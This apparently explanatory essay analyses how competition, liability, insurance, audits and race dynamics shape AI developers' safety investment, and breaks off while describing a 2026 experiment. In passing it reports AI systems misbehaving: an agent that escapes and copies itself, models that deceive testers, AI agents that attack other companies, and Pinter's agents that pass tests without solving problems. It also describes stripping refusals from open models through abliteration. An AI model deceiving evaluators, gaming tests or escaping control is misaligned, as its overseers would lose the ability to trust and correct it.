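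Even a court that works perfectly can't collect more money than a company has. If the developer in the example is worth $3 billion, full liability for a $10 billion accident exposes it to an expected loss of only $30 million, so it still won't spend $50 million. The gap between the expected harm and the company's expected loss grows as disasters become rarer and larger. A one-in-10,000 chance of $1 trillion of harm also has an expected cost of $100 million, but a company worth $100 billion would expect to lose only $10 million. Askell and colleagues note that companies might therefore give these extreme risks too little weight. Some disasters might also leave no functioning court to hear the case. Liability is thus weakest against the accidents that people most want to prevent.

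Insurance can turn the risk of a remote disaster into a yearly expense. Suppose the developer is liable for the full $10 billion and insures all of it. An insurer that checks for the safeguard could reduce the developer's premium by about $100 million, more than the safeguard's $50 million cost. But if the insurer charges the same price with or without the safeguard, the developer saves nothing by installing it and, being insured, has less to fear from an accident. If coverage is limited to $1 billion, the safeguard reduces expected claims by only $10 million, and the discount can't reasonably be much larger. Askell and colleagues warn that some AI harms could be too large for insurers as well as developers.

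Audits mainly change the chance of detection. In the testing example, raising it from 20% to 40% increases the developer's expected loss from $60 million to $120 million, enough to make cheating unprofitable. A well-meaning developer can also learn from an audit that its model is less safe than it thought. To help customers, though, an auditor has to publish a result they can understand and be willing to fail a company that may be paying its fees. A trustworthy certificate lets a buyer check a credence quality before signing a contract.

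A legal minimum standard also helps by raising *c*₀, the cost of making the worst product a company can sell, which reduces what a company can save by cheating. By Shapiro's reasoning, customers then need to pay a smaller premium to keep a good company honest, so regulating the worst developers can make it cheaper to buy from careful ones.

A large business customer, such as a bank, can test a model on its own cases, demand an audit, and write data protection and compensation into the contract. It is more likely than an individual subscriber to notice a problem, and the developer loses much more if it leaves. Business customers also give developers a reason to protect some people who aren't customers. A hospital has to answer to its patients, so it has reason to ask whether an AI tool will harm them, though much less reason to ask whether the same developer's model could help a stranger start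 an epidemic.

### Which kinds of safety customers should get

Market discipline should work best for everyday reliability, because customers suffer from a model's errors, usually notice them, and can try a competitor. Obedience to instructions should also improve, since customers will soon stop using an assistant that deletes files they told it to leave alone. Data protection is harder to observe, but a leak hurts the customer directly, and a business can pay an auditor to look for weaknesses before one happens.

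However, a model that obeys its customers can harm other people. A customer planning a cyberattack also wants a model that follows instructions, and a legitimate security tester may resent a model that refuses them both. Protecting the public can make a product less attractive, as Amodei's account of Anthropic's biological safeguards suggests. Competition for customers should therefore produce too few safeguards against misuse unless liability or regulation changes the incentives, and developers that add safeguards may even lose customers.

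Rare catastrophes are even harder for customers and reputation to prevent, because customers seldom get evidence of them in time and developers can't pay for the worst ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation for the damage it had done. They also consider an obscure company whose AI agent escapes and copies itself, though they regard catastrophic misalignment (an AI system acting against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale) as speculative. They expect developers to treat a model's deception of its testers as an engineering problem. Developers may well solve it, but a customer who sees only good behavior can't tell whether they have.

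Customers have the least influence over a model that a developer never sells. Askell and colleagues consider a sudden leap in AI that gives one company a huge advantage, and conclude that market feedback and liability might do little to make its development safe. A developer that uses an unreleased model to build the next one is in a milder version of this position. Customers may eventually reject the finished product, but they cannot object to how the developer used the unreleased model internally.

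## The case for having many developers

One reason to want several developers instead of one is that a rival with an equally capable model may be able to limit what a developer does with a model it never sells. Customers can't object to such a model. Supporters also argue that with several developers, no single company's blind spot decides the outcome, companies try more technical approaches, and competitors expose one another's faults.

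### Wide distribution as a safeguard

OpenAI began with this idea in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It said in its launch statement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as widely distributed as possible (OpenAI, 2015). Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and said, "We think probably many is good" (excerpted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*). He hoped each person would have an AI that worked as an extension of themselves, as email and phone apps do, rather than face one large central intelligence.

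OpenAI's founders had reservations about distributing AI widely. Their launch statement, as reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", though the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". On an early mission page, OpenAI also said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when they raised safety concerns.

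Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, ran nine Twitter polls about the concentration of AI. Clark (2023) reports in *Import AI 351* that in all nine, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting one group monopolize it, though he calls the polls extremely unscientific. Buterin shares the worry, and Unchained quotes him complaining about plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power".

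In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes more than increasing the number of developers. He argues for decentralized, democratic and "defensive" acceleration, which means favoring technologies that help people protect themselves over those that help them cause harm. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), he also proposed legal liability for AI's users and developers, and a hardware-based "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%.

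Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, bases his case more on distributing AI widely. In a 2024 post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that open-source AI would prevent power from being concentrated in a few companies and help society deploy the technology "more evenly and safely". Two years later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he called balance of power the foundation of safety. He argued that because people disagree about values, a single superintelligence would have to favor some people's values over others'. He wants billions of people to have agents that serve their own goals, and he wants several frontier developers whose models have different values and can check one another. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a developer to train powerful models and keep them for itself, even for responsible reasons.

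Zuckerberg also has a commercial interest in this argument. Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Fortune, 2026), and it launched a new family of open-weight models on the day he published the essay (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

Arguments for having many developers can combine two kinds of distribution, spreading AI development across several companies and giving everyone access to the strongest models. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few AIs compete in a fairly stable balance, from a world of almost infinitely many AIs. Five companies could check one another without giving everyone their strongest models, so an argument for having a fifth company does not by itself justify open weights.

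### How several developers can catch one mistake

Suppose three reviewers examine a model and each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they always miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 30%.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If one flaw in ten is invisible to every existing method, and each reviewer independently misses about 22% of the rest, each reviewer still misses 30% of flaws overall, but the chance that all three miss a given flaw rises to about 11%. A hundred more reviewers using the same methods could not bring that chance below 10%, whereas one reviewer with a new method might. The argument therefore supports having varied methods more than having many reviewers.

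Several features of the industry reduce variety. Vipra and Korinek noted that new companies have to fill some jobs with people from the market leaders, who presumably bring their former employers' methods with them. Some developers also train their models on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice known as distillation, which could pass on flaws as well as abilities. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg defends distillation and says that competitors absorb innovations within months. This may help challengers catch up, but it weakens his case that rivals will be different enough to check one another. Similarly, if every developer adopts Anthropic's tests, the least careful ones may improve, but all of them may come to miss the same problems Anthropic does. Researchers can measure how often different companies' models fail in the same way.

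Variety can also help developers find solutions. If five teams try different approaches to a safety problem and each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A single company could fund all five teams, but its managers might cancel the four that looked unpromising. If each team works at a different company, no one manager can cancel four of them. However, the public gets the full benefit only if the successful company shares its solution and the others use it.

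The three reviewers in the first example all examine the same model, and the calculation matters only if someone acts on what they find. Rival companies usually have less access and no power to stop a release. They can test a competitor's product once it is on sale and criticize its published safety claims, but they can't inspect what the competitor keeps secret. Vipra and Korinek reported that OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture, citing competition and safety, and that after ChatGPT appeared, Google began holding back AI papers until it had turned the research into products. Competition therefore encourages companies to hide their own faults as well as look for their rivals'. A company also has little reason to publicize a rival's fault if its own models share it.

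### When one failure is enough

Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. With five developers, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single developer.

The combined risk is higher when the developers' failures are independent. If all five always failed together, the yearly chance of disaster would stay at 5%. Using different methods helps reviewers notice flaws, but it also increases the number of ways an accident can happen.

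The comparison assumes that a developer with rivals is as dangerous as a monopolist, which supporters of competition would dispute. For five developers to match a monopolist with a 5% yearly risk, mutual checking and the other benefits of rivalry would have to cut each developer's risk by four fifths, to about 1%. Alternatively, a monopolist that nobody could check might be so careless that its own risk exceeded 23%, the combined risk of five developers at 5% each. The case for many developers depends on effects of roughly this size whenever one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

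A single failure can cause serious harm if a model helps someone start an epidemic, or escapes its developer's control and attacks outside systems. Fortune reported that Zuckerberg published his essay days after a Meta model hacked another company. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, responded by urging governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

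The reviewers' calculation applies to harms that occur only if every safeguard fails. A hospital might run two companies' models on the same scan and call a doctor if they disagree. A business with two interchangeable suppliers stops work only if both are unavailable. If each has an independent 5% chance of being down on a given day, both will be down on 0.25% of days.

Other harms fall between these cases. Vipra and Korinek worried about one model supporting everything from customer service to manufacturing, because an error or an attack on its training data could affect many industries at once. Its owner could also cut off businesses that depended on it. If five equally reliable suppliers each served a fifth of the economy, the average loss would be the same, since the risk to each customer wouldn't change. But a failure across the whole economy would be much less likely, which is valuable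 if society can recover more easily from several small failures than from one huge one.

Zuckerberg's examples in the Meta essay work best for contests between people, where each side can use AI to answer the other. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, he expects that courts would be fairer than they are today. Cybersecurity partly fits, because defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and repair weaknesses. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities.

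The argument applies much less well to biology. Giving everyone a model that can design a pathogen doesn't protect them from a pathogen that one person makes with it. They would need a vaccine or treatment, and time to produce it. Zuckerberg proposes controls on dangerous physical materials and faster approval of new medicines, and says developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. Waiting for harmful examples is risky because the first could be an epidemic. Buterin's emphasis on defensive technology addresses the problem more directly, because it prioritizes protection before an attack happens.

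### Releases that any one developer can make

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg identified a related problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of whether it will do good. The person with the most optimistic estimate then decides for the whole group. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

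Open-weight models create the same situation, because one developer's release makes a capability permanently available to everyone. Suppose five developers could each publish an equivalent model, and publication would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking publication is beneficial, and acts on its own judgment, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. If publication required three of the five to agree, the chance would be less than 1%. Nobody in this example is reckless or trying to win a race, so better intentions would not solve the problem.

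Publishing a model's weights can help people attack other companies' closed models. Vipra and Korinek described how programmers used the weights of Meta's Llama to develop attacks that also got around the safeguards on ChatGPT, Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and Claude.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position give weight to what the others in the group think, even when they feel confident. A developer about to publish the kind of model that four capable rivals have withheld should ask whether those rivals noticed a danger it missed. But their restraint is weak evidence of danger if they withheld their models only to protect sales. And Zuckerberg would presumably see an agreement among a few companies to withhold their best models as an example of the concentration he fears.

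### The economic argument for fewer developers

If each additional developer can add so much risk, a single careful company might seem safer. High training costs already favor concentration, and Vipra and Korinek added that one general model can do many jobs, from planning holidays to checking code. On efficiency alone, they thought one producer would be best, because several companies training similar models would duplicate the expense. Scarce data, chips and skilled staff also make it hard for newcomers to compete.

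Vipra and Korinek thought concentration could ease the pressure to rush, give governments more time to make rules, and leave regulators with fewer companies to watch. A small group of companies might also find it easier to agree not to race, and Vipra and Korinek wanted competition authorities to clarify which safety agreements they would allow. Monopolists tend to sell less at a higher price, which economists normally count as a drawback, but this could be useful if the product harms people who neither make nor buy it.

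However, most of these advantages depend on the monopolist being responsible, and Vipra and Korinek noted that the profit motive could undermine a company's promises to put safety first. Monopoly profits could also pay for more powerful models sooner, especially if the company used its buying power to corner the supply of chips and researchers. The company would also have more money for lobbying, which might weaken the regulators who were supposed to replace competition as a check. Vipra and Korinek therefore didn't want governments to choose the number of developers. They favored safety standards and wanted authorities to stop established companies from shutting out newcomers.

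Concentration at the frontier may also do little to reduce the number of companies that can cause harm. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition just behind the leaders, partly from open models. The companies behind the leaders can eventually build models as dangerous as those only the leaders could build before. A careful monopolist at the frontier would then be one of many developers capable of causing the same disaster, unless governments restricted the others too.

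### Keeping rivals evenly matched

A balance of power works only while no developer gets too far ahead. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg concedes that self-improving AI could upset the balance, perhaps by getting 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. With that advantage, a developer with 2% of the world's computing power would have about twice the effective capacity of everyone else combined.

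Zuckerberg suggests that several developers might reach this stage at about the same time, and that their systems might check one another if some were benevolent. But he sees no clear way to count on a superintelligence being benevolent if people don't direct it. He therefore wants Meta and other companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. He also says a developer will fall behind unless it lets its AI use substantial computing power to improve itself. On this view, a developer that pauses to fix a dangerous flaw weakens the balance meant to keep everyone safe, so even a careful company has a reason to keep going.

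## The case that competition erodes safety

Developers can enter a race to the bottom on safety even if none of them is reckless or misjudges the danger. A developer may keep going because it fears, perhaps correctly, that its rivals will overtake it. Researchers have built several models of how sensible companies can end up in such a race, but changing a few assumptions in those models can make competition improve safety instead.

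### Why a small lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

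A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can still win if it undercuts the leader's safety by more than Δ. It can expect a payoff of almost *s* − Δ from doing so, where *s* is the leader's safety, or (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win. Overtaking stops being attractive once *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

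*s* = Δ/*e* if Δ is less than *e*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could have won with a level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3 instead of the 0.1 it would expect from losing. With a lead of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. A leader that is ahead by 0.8 or more can be completely safe and still win.

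This leaves both teams worse off. At a lead of 0.2, the leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the runner-up's is 0.05. If both were completely safe, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would be four times as high, at 1 and 0.2. But if only the leader became completely safe, the runner-up would have an incentive to choose a safety level just under 0.8 and win.

Adding competitors usually reduces safety. The table shows results from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.

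| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 38% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because the gap between the top two tends to shrink. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and talent matters far more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

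Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. This is a reason to worry about developers advertising how capable their AI systems are, but it is little reason to keep safeguards secret, since teams in the model can't make or check promises about safety.

### When carelessness spreads

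Armstrong's teams calculate their best move, whereas the developers in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) copy whatever has worked for others. These developers earn a modest benefit in each of many rounds, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize, or shares it in a tie. A safe developer moves at a speed of 1 and loses some of its winnings to precautions each round. An unsafe developer avoids that loss and moves at a higher speed, *v*, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings.

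When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the cost of being safe. Two unsafe developers finish sooner than two safe ones, so they earn the prize at a faster rate, but they may lose it to a setback. If unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones, the two unsafe developers would both do better by being safe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe developer that competes against a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe behavior spreads only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

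For unsafe developers that move 1.5 times as fast, the results are as follows.

| Chance of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | Behavior that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

If unsafe developers have a 60% chance of a setback and two safe developers earn 1 each, two unsafe developers earn 0.6 each on average (1.5 × 0.4). But an unsafe developer racing a safe one earns 1.2 on average, and the safe one earns almost nothing. Each developer therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were safe.

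Han and colleagues also included developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, but this didn't shift the boundaries. With more than two developers, the region in which safe behavior spreads disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory version of the race in which participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

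When the race is long, regular earnings matter more than the prize for winning, and safe developers prevail unless setbacks and detection are both unlikely. Han and colleagues found that developers in long races can be too careful, and they suggested encouraging some risk-taking. But they measured welfare by the developers' average payoff. Counting bystanders who could be hurt would strengthen the case for caution, both in long races and in the region where the table lists unsafe development as the better choice.

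Developers' beliefs about how close they are to the finish may matter as much as how close they actually are. A company that expects superintelligence within two years has the incentives of a short race, even if it is wrong.

### When it makes sense to cooperate

Askell and colleagues worked out when a developer should be careful without knowing whether its rival will be. Suppose it thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*. Being careful is rational if

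*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Here *a* is the developer's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it cuts corners while the rival is careful, and *d* if both cut corners.

Suppose two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 12 and the careful one gets 0. Both companies prefer the outcome where both are careful, but no amount of trust is enough to produce it, because cutting corners has a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Now suppose fines or lost customers reduce the payoff from cutting corners alone from 12 to 8. Being careful becomes rational for a company that is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will be careful. If the payoff from being careful alone also rises from 0 to 2, the company needs to be only more than half confident.

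Askell and colleagues list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: more trust, larger gains when everyone is careful, smaller losses for a company that is careful alone, less to gain from exploiting a careful rival, and worse results when everyone cuts corners. Some of these are partly under the companies' control. In 2018, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. If rivals believed such a promise, they would have less reason to rush as they neared AGI.

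Cooperation is also easier when companies interact repeatedly, since they can punish each other for cutting corners. Askell and colleagues therefore think that treating the race as a single decision makes cooperation look harder than it is. But they add that very rapid progress would leave fewer chances to retaliate, and that close competition between the leaders increases the temptation to cheat.

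Companies may also struggle to know whether a rival has kept its word. The American nuclear industry has run a fairly successful program of inspections and shared practices, while a similar effort in the chemical industry has done less well. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear program may have done better because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties. If that is right, AI companies may need outside enforcement even for rules they all want.

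### How much depends on the prize

Armstrong's enmity partly reflects how much the winner takes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reduced the winner's share by having developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. The leader in the earlier example had a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8. If the winner will donate half its profits to causes that every developer values 60% as highly as winning the money itself, losing is less painful and the effective enmity falls to 0.5. The leader's safety then rises from 0.25 to 0.4. That still leaves a 60% chance of disaster, and Bova and colleagues concede that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

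AI development may not have a finish line. Askell and colleagues consider a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead rather than to reach a particular endpoint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival countries and allows the winner's advantage to range from nothing to everything. Even a small or temporary advantage creates some pressure to cut safety when a rival is close.

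In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of the danger comes from the prize for winning the race. He modeled three developers during a period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limits the share of computing power each can devote to making models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The extra time reduces the risk because safety researchers keep learning.

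In Gan's model, developers rush for two reasons. Each wants to beat the others to the prize, and each bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds (an externality). Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if Gan removes the externality first, and its average share across the two orders is 65%. If racing instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, that average falls to 44%.

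The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that his developers would race at the assumed pace. The model therefore can't establish that real companies would race this hard, but it is more useful for comparing policies if they do. For example, making every racing developer devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. Gan likewise doubts that the White House accord would slow a race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

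Gan also found that if every developer published its discoveries about capability immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Developers actually publish late and keep some of their research private, so this finding supports Zuckerberg's case for openness only under conditions that the industry doesn't meet.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. Once the number of companies passes a critical threshold, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off, because a company that would prefer nobody build AGI can still want to be first if somebody will.

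### What developers know about the danger

The teams in Armstrong's model know exactly how likely a disaster is, but real developers have to guess. A company that underestimates the risk may not see any conflict between its own interest and everyone else's. In Han's example, a developer that puts the chance of a setback at 20% will think that speed is best for the whole group. If the true figure is 60%, the developer will fail to see that both companies would gain from an agreement. Offering it a treaty won't help much until it raises its estimate of the risk.

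*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy AI too early, but that uncertainty can also lead a company to wait and learn from a rival's experience. Early deployment is more likely when the companies use similar technology. Varied methods may therefore reduce the pressure to rush, and may also make it less likely that every developer misses the same flaw.

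*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing companies that keep adjusting their speed and share the risk of a disaster. In the model, the companies will not race forever if the risk is high enough. When they are tied, they can both pause if their technology is only somewhat beyond a safety threshold, but they race if it is far beyond that threshold. Mutual restraint may therefore be easier to arrange early than after both companies have pushed well past what they know how to control.

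According to Gan's summary of Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that ignorance is safest. The difference probably comes from what the companies can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that knows a rival is close can only use that knowledge to decide how much safety to cut. Companies that can watch each other over time can also slow down on the condition that their rivals do too. Frontier developers are closer to the second situation because they release models every few months, although they can't easily see what a rival is doing with an unreleased model.

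### When safety makes a better product

The pessimistic results depend most heavily on the assumption that safety slows a developer down. In Armstrong's model, complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. If it instead lowers the score by *k* points, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, reducing *k* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5, and reducing *k* to 0.25 allows complete safety.

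If safety work doesn't slow a team down, or even helps it win, *k* is zero or negative. Every team then chooses complete safety, and the same model produces a race to the top. Han's short race changes in the same way. If safe developers are just as fast, an unsafe rival can at best tie with them, so it gains nothing by risking a setback.

The value of *k* depends on the kind of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably probably makes it easier to sell. Waiting 14 days before using a new model to build its successor delays the successor, however well the wait goes. If customers can recognize and reward a precaution, a developer loses less by taking it, so the conditions under which reputation works also affect whether competition improves or erodes safety.

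Slowing down helps safety only if somebody uses the time, for example to test the model or fix its faults. Gan describes a case in which the danger comes only from having a model in use and nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. In that case, a longer wait only adds months of exposure.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which competition does raise spending on safety. Several businesses, such as travel agencies, use one provider's AI to serve their customers. The AI's mistakes cost these businesses money, for instance when a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking. Extra safety training reduces these mistakes without making the chatbot less useful.

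A safer chatbot also lets an agency take business from its competitors. Suppose two agencies sell moderately similar services and each earns $4 million. In Tsoy's model of the market, if safety training cuts one agency's cost per sale from 50 cents to 40, its profit before paying for the training rises to about $6.4 million, while its rival's falls to about $3.5 million. The agency would spend up to $2.4 million on the training, even though the two agencies together gain only $1.9 million from it. Competition thus leads them to buy more safety than would maximize their combined profit.

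This is a real race to the top, but it is among the AI developer's customers. Tsoy found that the developer itself may invest too little in safety because it can't collect the full value of that work in fees. His result is good evidence that companies will compete to prevent mistakes that cost them money, but he excluded catastrophic risks, so it doesn't apply to those harder dangers.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents inside companies that divert some computing power to things their owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. When this happens across the economy, companies get less useful work from AI and need fewer employees, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because Pinter assumes the agents also care somewhat about profit, they divert less.

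This market discipline helps, but it weakens as the risk shared by all companies grows. In Pinter's model, more diversion raises the chance of a disaster that hurts every company. That lowers expected profits but not the agents' test scores, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agents. The economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Each company also ignores how much its own AI adds to the shared risk, which can lead all of them to install too much AI. Pinter found that companies could do better by jointly moving some spending from AI capacity to checking what their agents do.

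### What experts expect

In a late 2025 survey, 272 AI experts rated competitive dynamics among the most severe of 24 risks from AI (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The average severity score was 3.49 out of 5, level at the top with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The survey ran in three rounds, and between rounds the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers.

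If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% on average. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. The experts may consider racing fairly easy to reduce, though Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a high starting estimate also has more room to fall. The researchers described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have pictured different policies.

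The survey can't settle whether competition does more harm than good, because it defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers or states releasing unsafe systems. The experts estimated how bad such a race would be, and were not asked how often competition improves safety. The panel is also not entirely independent of the models, since Han is one of the study's many co-authors, a number of whom also took part as experts. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

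The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same competitive pressure on safety. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which is evidence against the view that competition makes every developer cut safety wherever it can. But the report finds little evidence so far on how well those measures work over the long term.

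## Why a challenger may reject the leaders' safety norms

A challenger is a developer, sometimes a new entrant, that is trying to catch up with the leaders. Even if every leading company adopted the same careful practices, a challenger could refuse them and build a dangerous model a few months later. It has commercial reasons to refuse, and its managers may also sincerely object to rules that their strongest competitors wrote.

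### Catching up by taking risks

Economists use tournament theory to study contests that reward rank rather than absolute performance, such as competition for a promotion. In these contests, whoever is behind has more reason to gamble.

Suppose the leader's next model will score 80 on a test that buyers care about. With a careful plan, a challenger's likely scores form a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 points, so it has about a 2% chance of beating the leader. A riskier plan that doubles the standard deviation to 10 points without changing the average raises that chance to about 16%. Even if the riskier plan also lowered the average by 2 points, the challenger would have about a 12% chance. For a company 10 points ahead of its rival, doubling the standard deviation would cut the chance of winning from 98% to 84%.

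The challenger gambles because finishing 30 points behind is little worse for it than finishing 10 behind. If the reward for second place were large, the challenger would have more to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews earlier contest experiments. People in those experiments often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward, but the results also varied with the rules, gender and whether people had won or lost before.

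Some gambles endanger nobody. An unusual training method, for example, may simply fail. The worrying gambles, such as letting an unreleased model rewrite its own training code with little supervision, can produce either a leap in capability or an accident. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives an example from aviation, in which pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Boeing was already an established company, so even an incumbent can act like a challenger when it falls behind.

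### Less to lose, and more users to win

A newcomer has less reputation to lose. In the earlier example, customers' trust was worth $300 million to a developer that could save $100 million by skipping its tests. If a newcomer's reputation is worth only $30 million, it would profit from skipping the tests even if customers were certain to find out. This applies less to a challenger like Meta, because an AI scandal could damage its other businesses.

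A challenger can also serve people whom the leaders turn away. Suppose a leader with 100 million users refuses requests that matter to 2% of them. The leader can probably tolerate losing those 2 million people, but a challenger with 1 million users would triple in size if it attracted them all. Many of them may want something harmless, such as help with a violent novel or a legitimate security test, but a permissive challenger also attracts the few who want something harmful.

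A developer that publishes its model's weights can reach these users without offering a permissive product itself, because other people make "abliterated" versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, says in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that abliteration removes refusals without making a model more capable. The developer can point to the safeguards on its official version while gaining popularity from the modified ones.

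A challenger can use published safety research without paying for it. If a leader spends a fifth of its budget on such research, a rival that spends nothing on it can put the same share of its own budget into capability. The rival can also adopt only the methods that help sales. For example, it might skip a test for weapons knowledge but adopt a technique that makes a model follow instructions better.

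A challenger also gains when the leaders are cautious. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. At that distance, a leader that delays its next model by two months loses almost half its lead unless its rivals also slow down.

### An experiment with paired players

In a 2026 experiment, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the earlier model of how carelessness spreads, tested how people behave in a simplified race. Participants played companies competing in pairs. In each round, both chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more immediate points, 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

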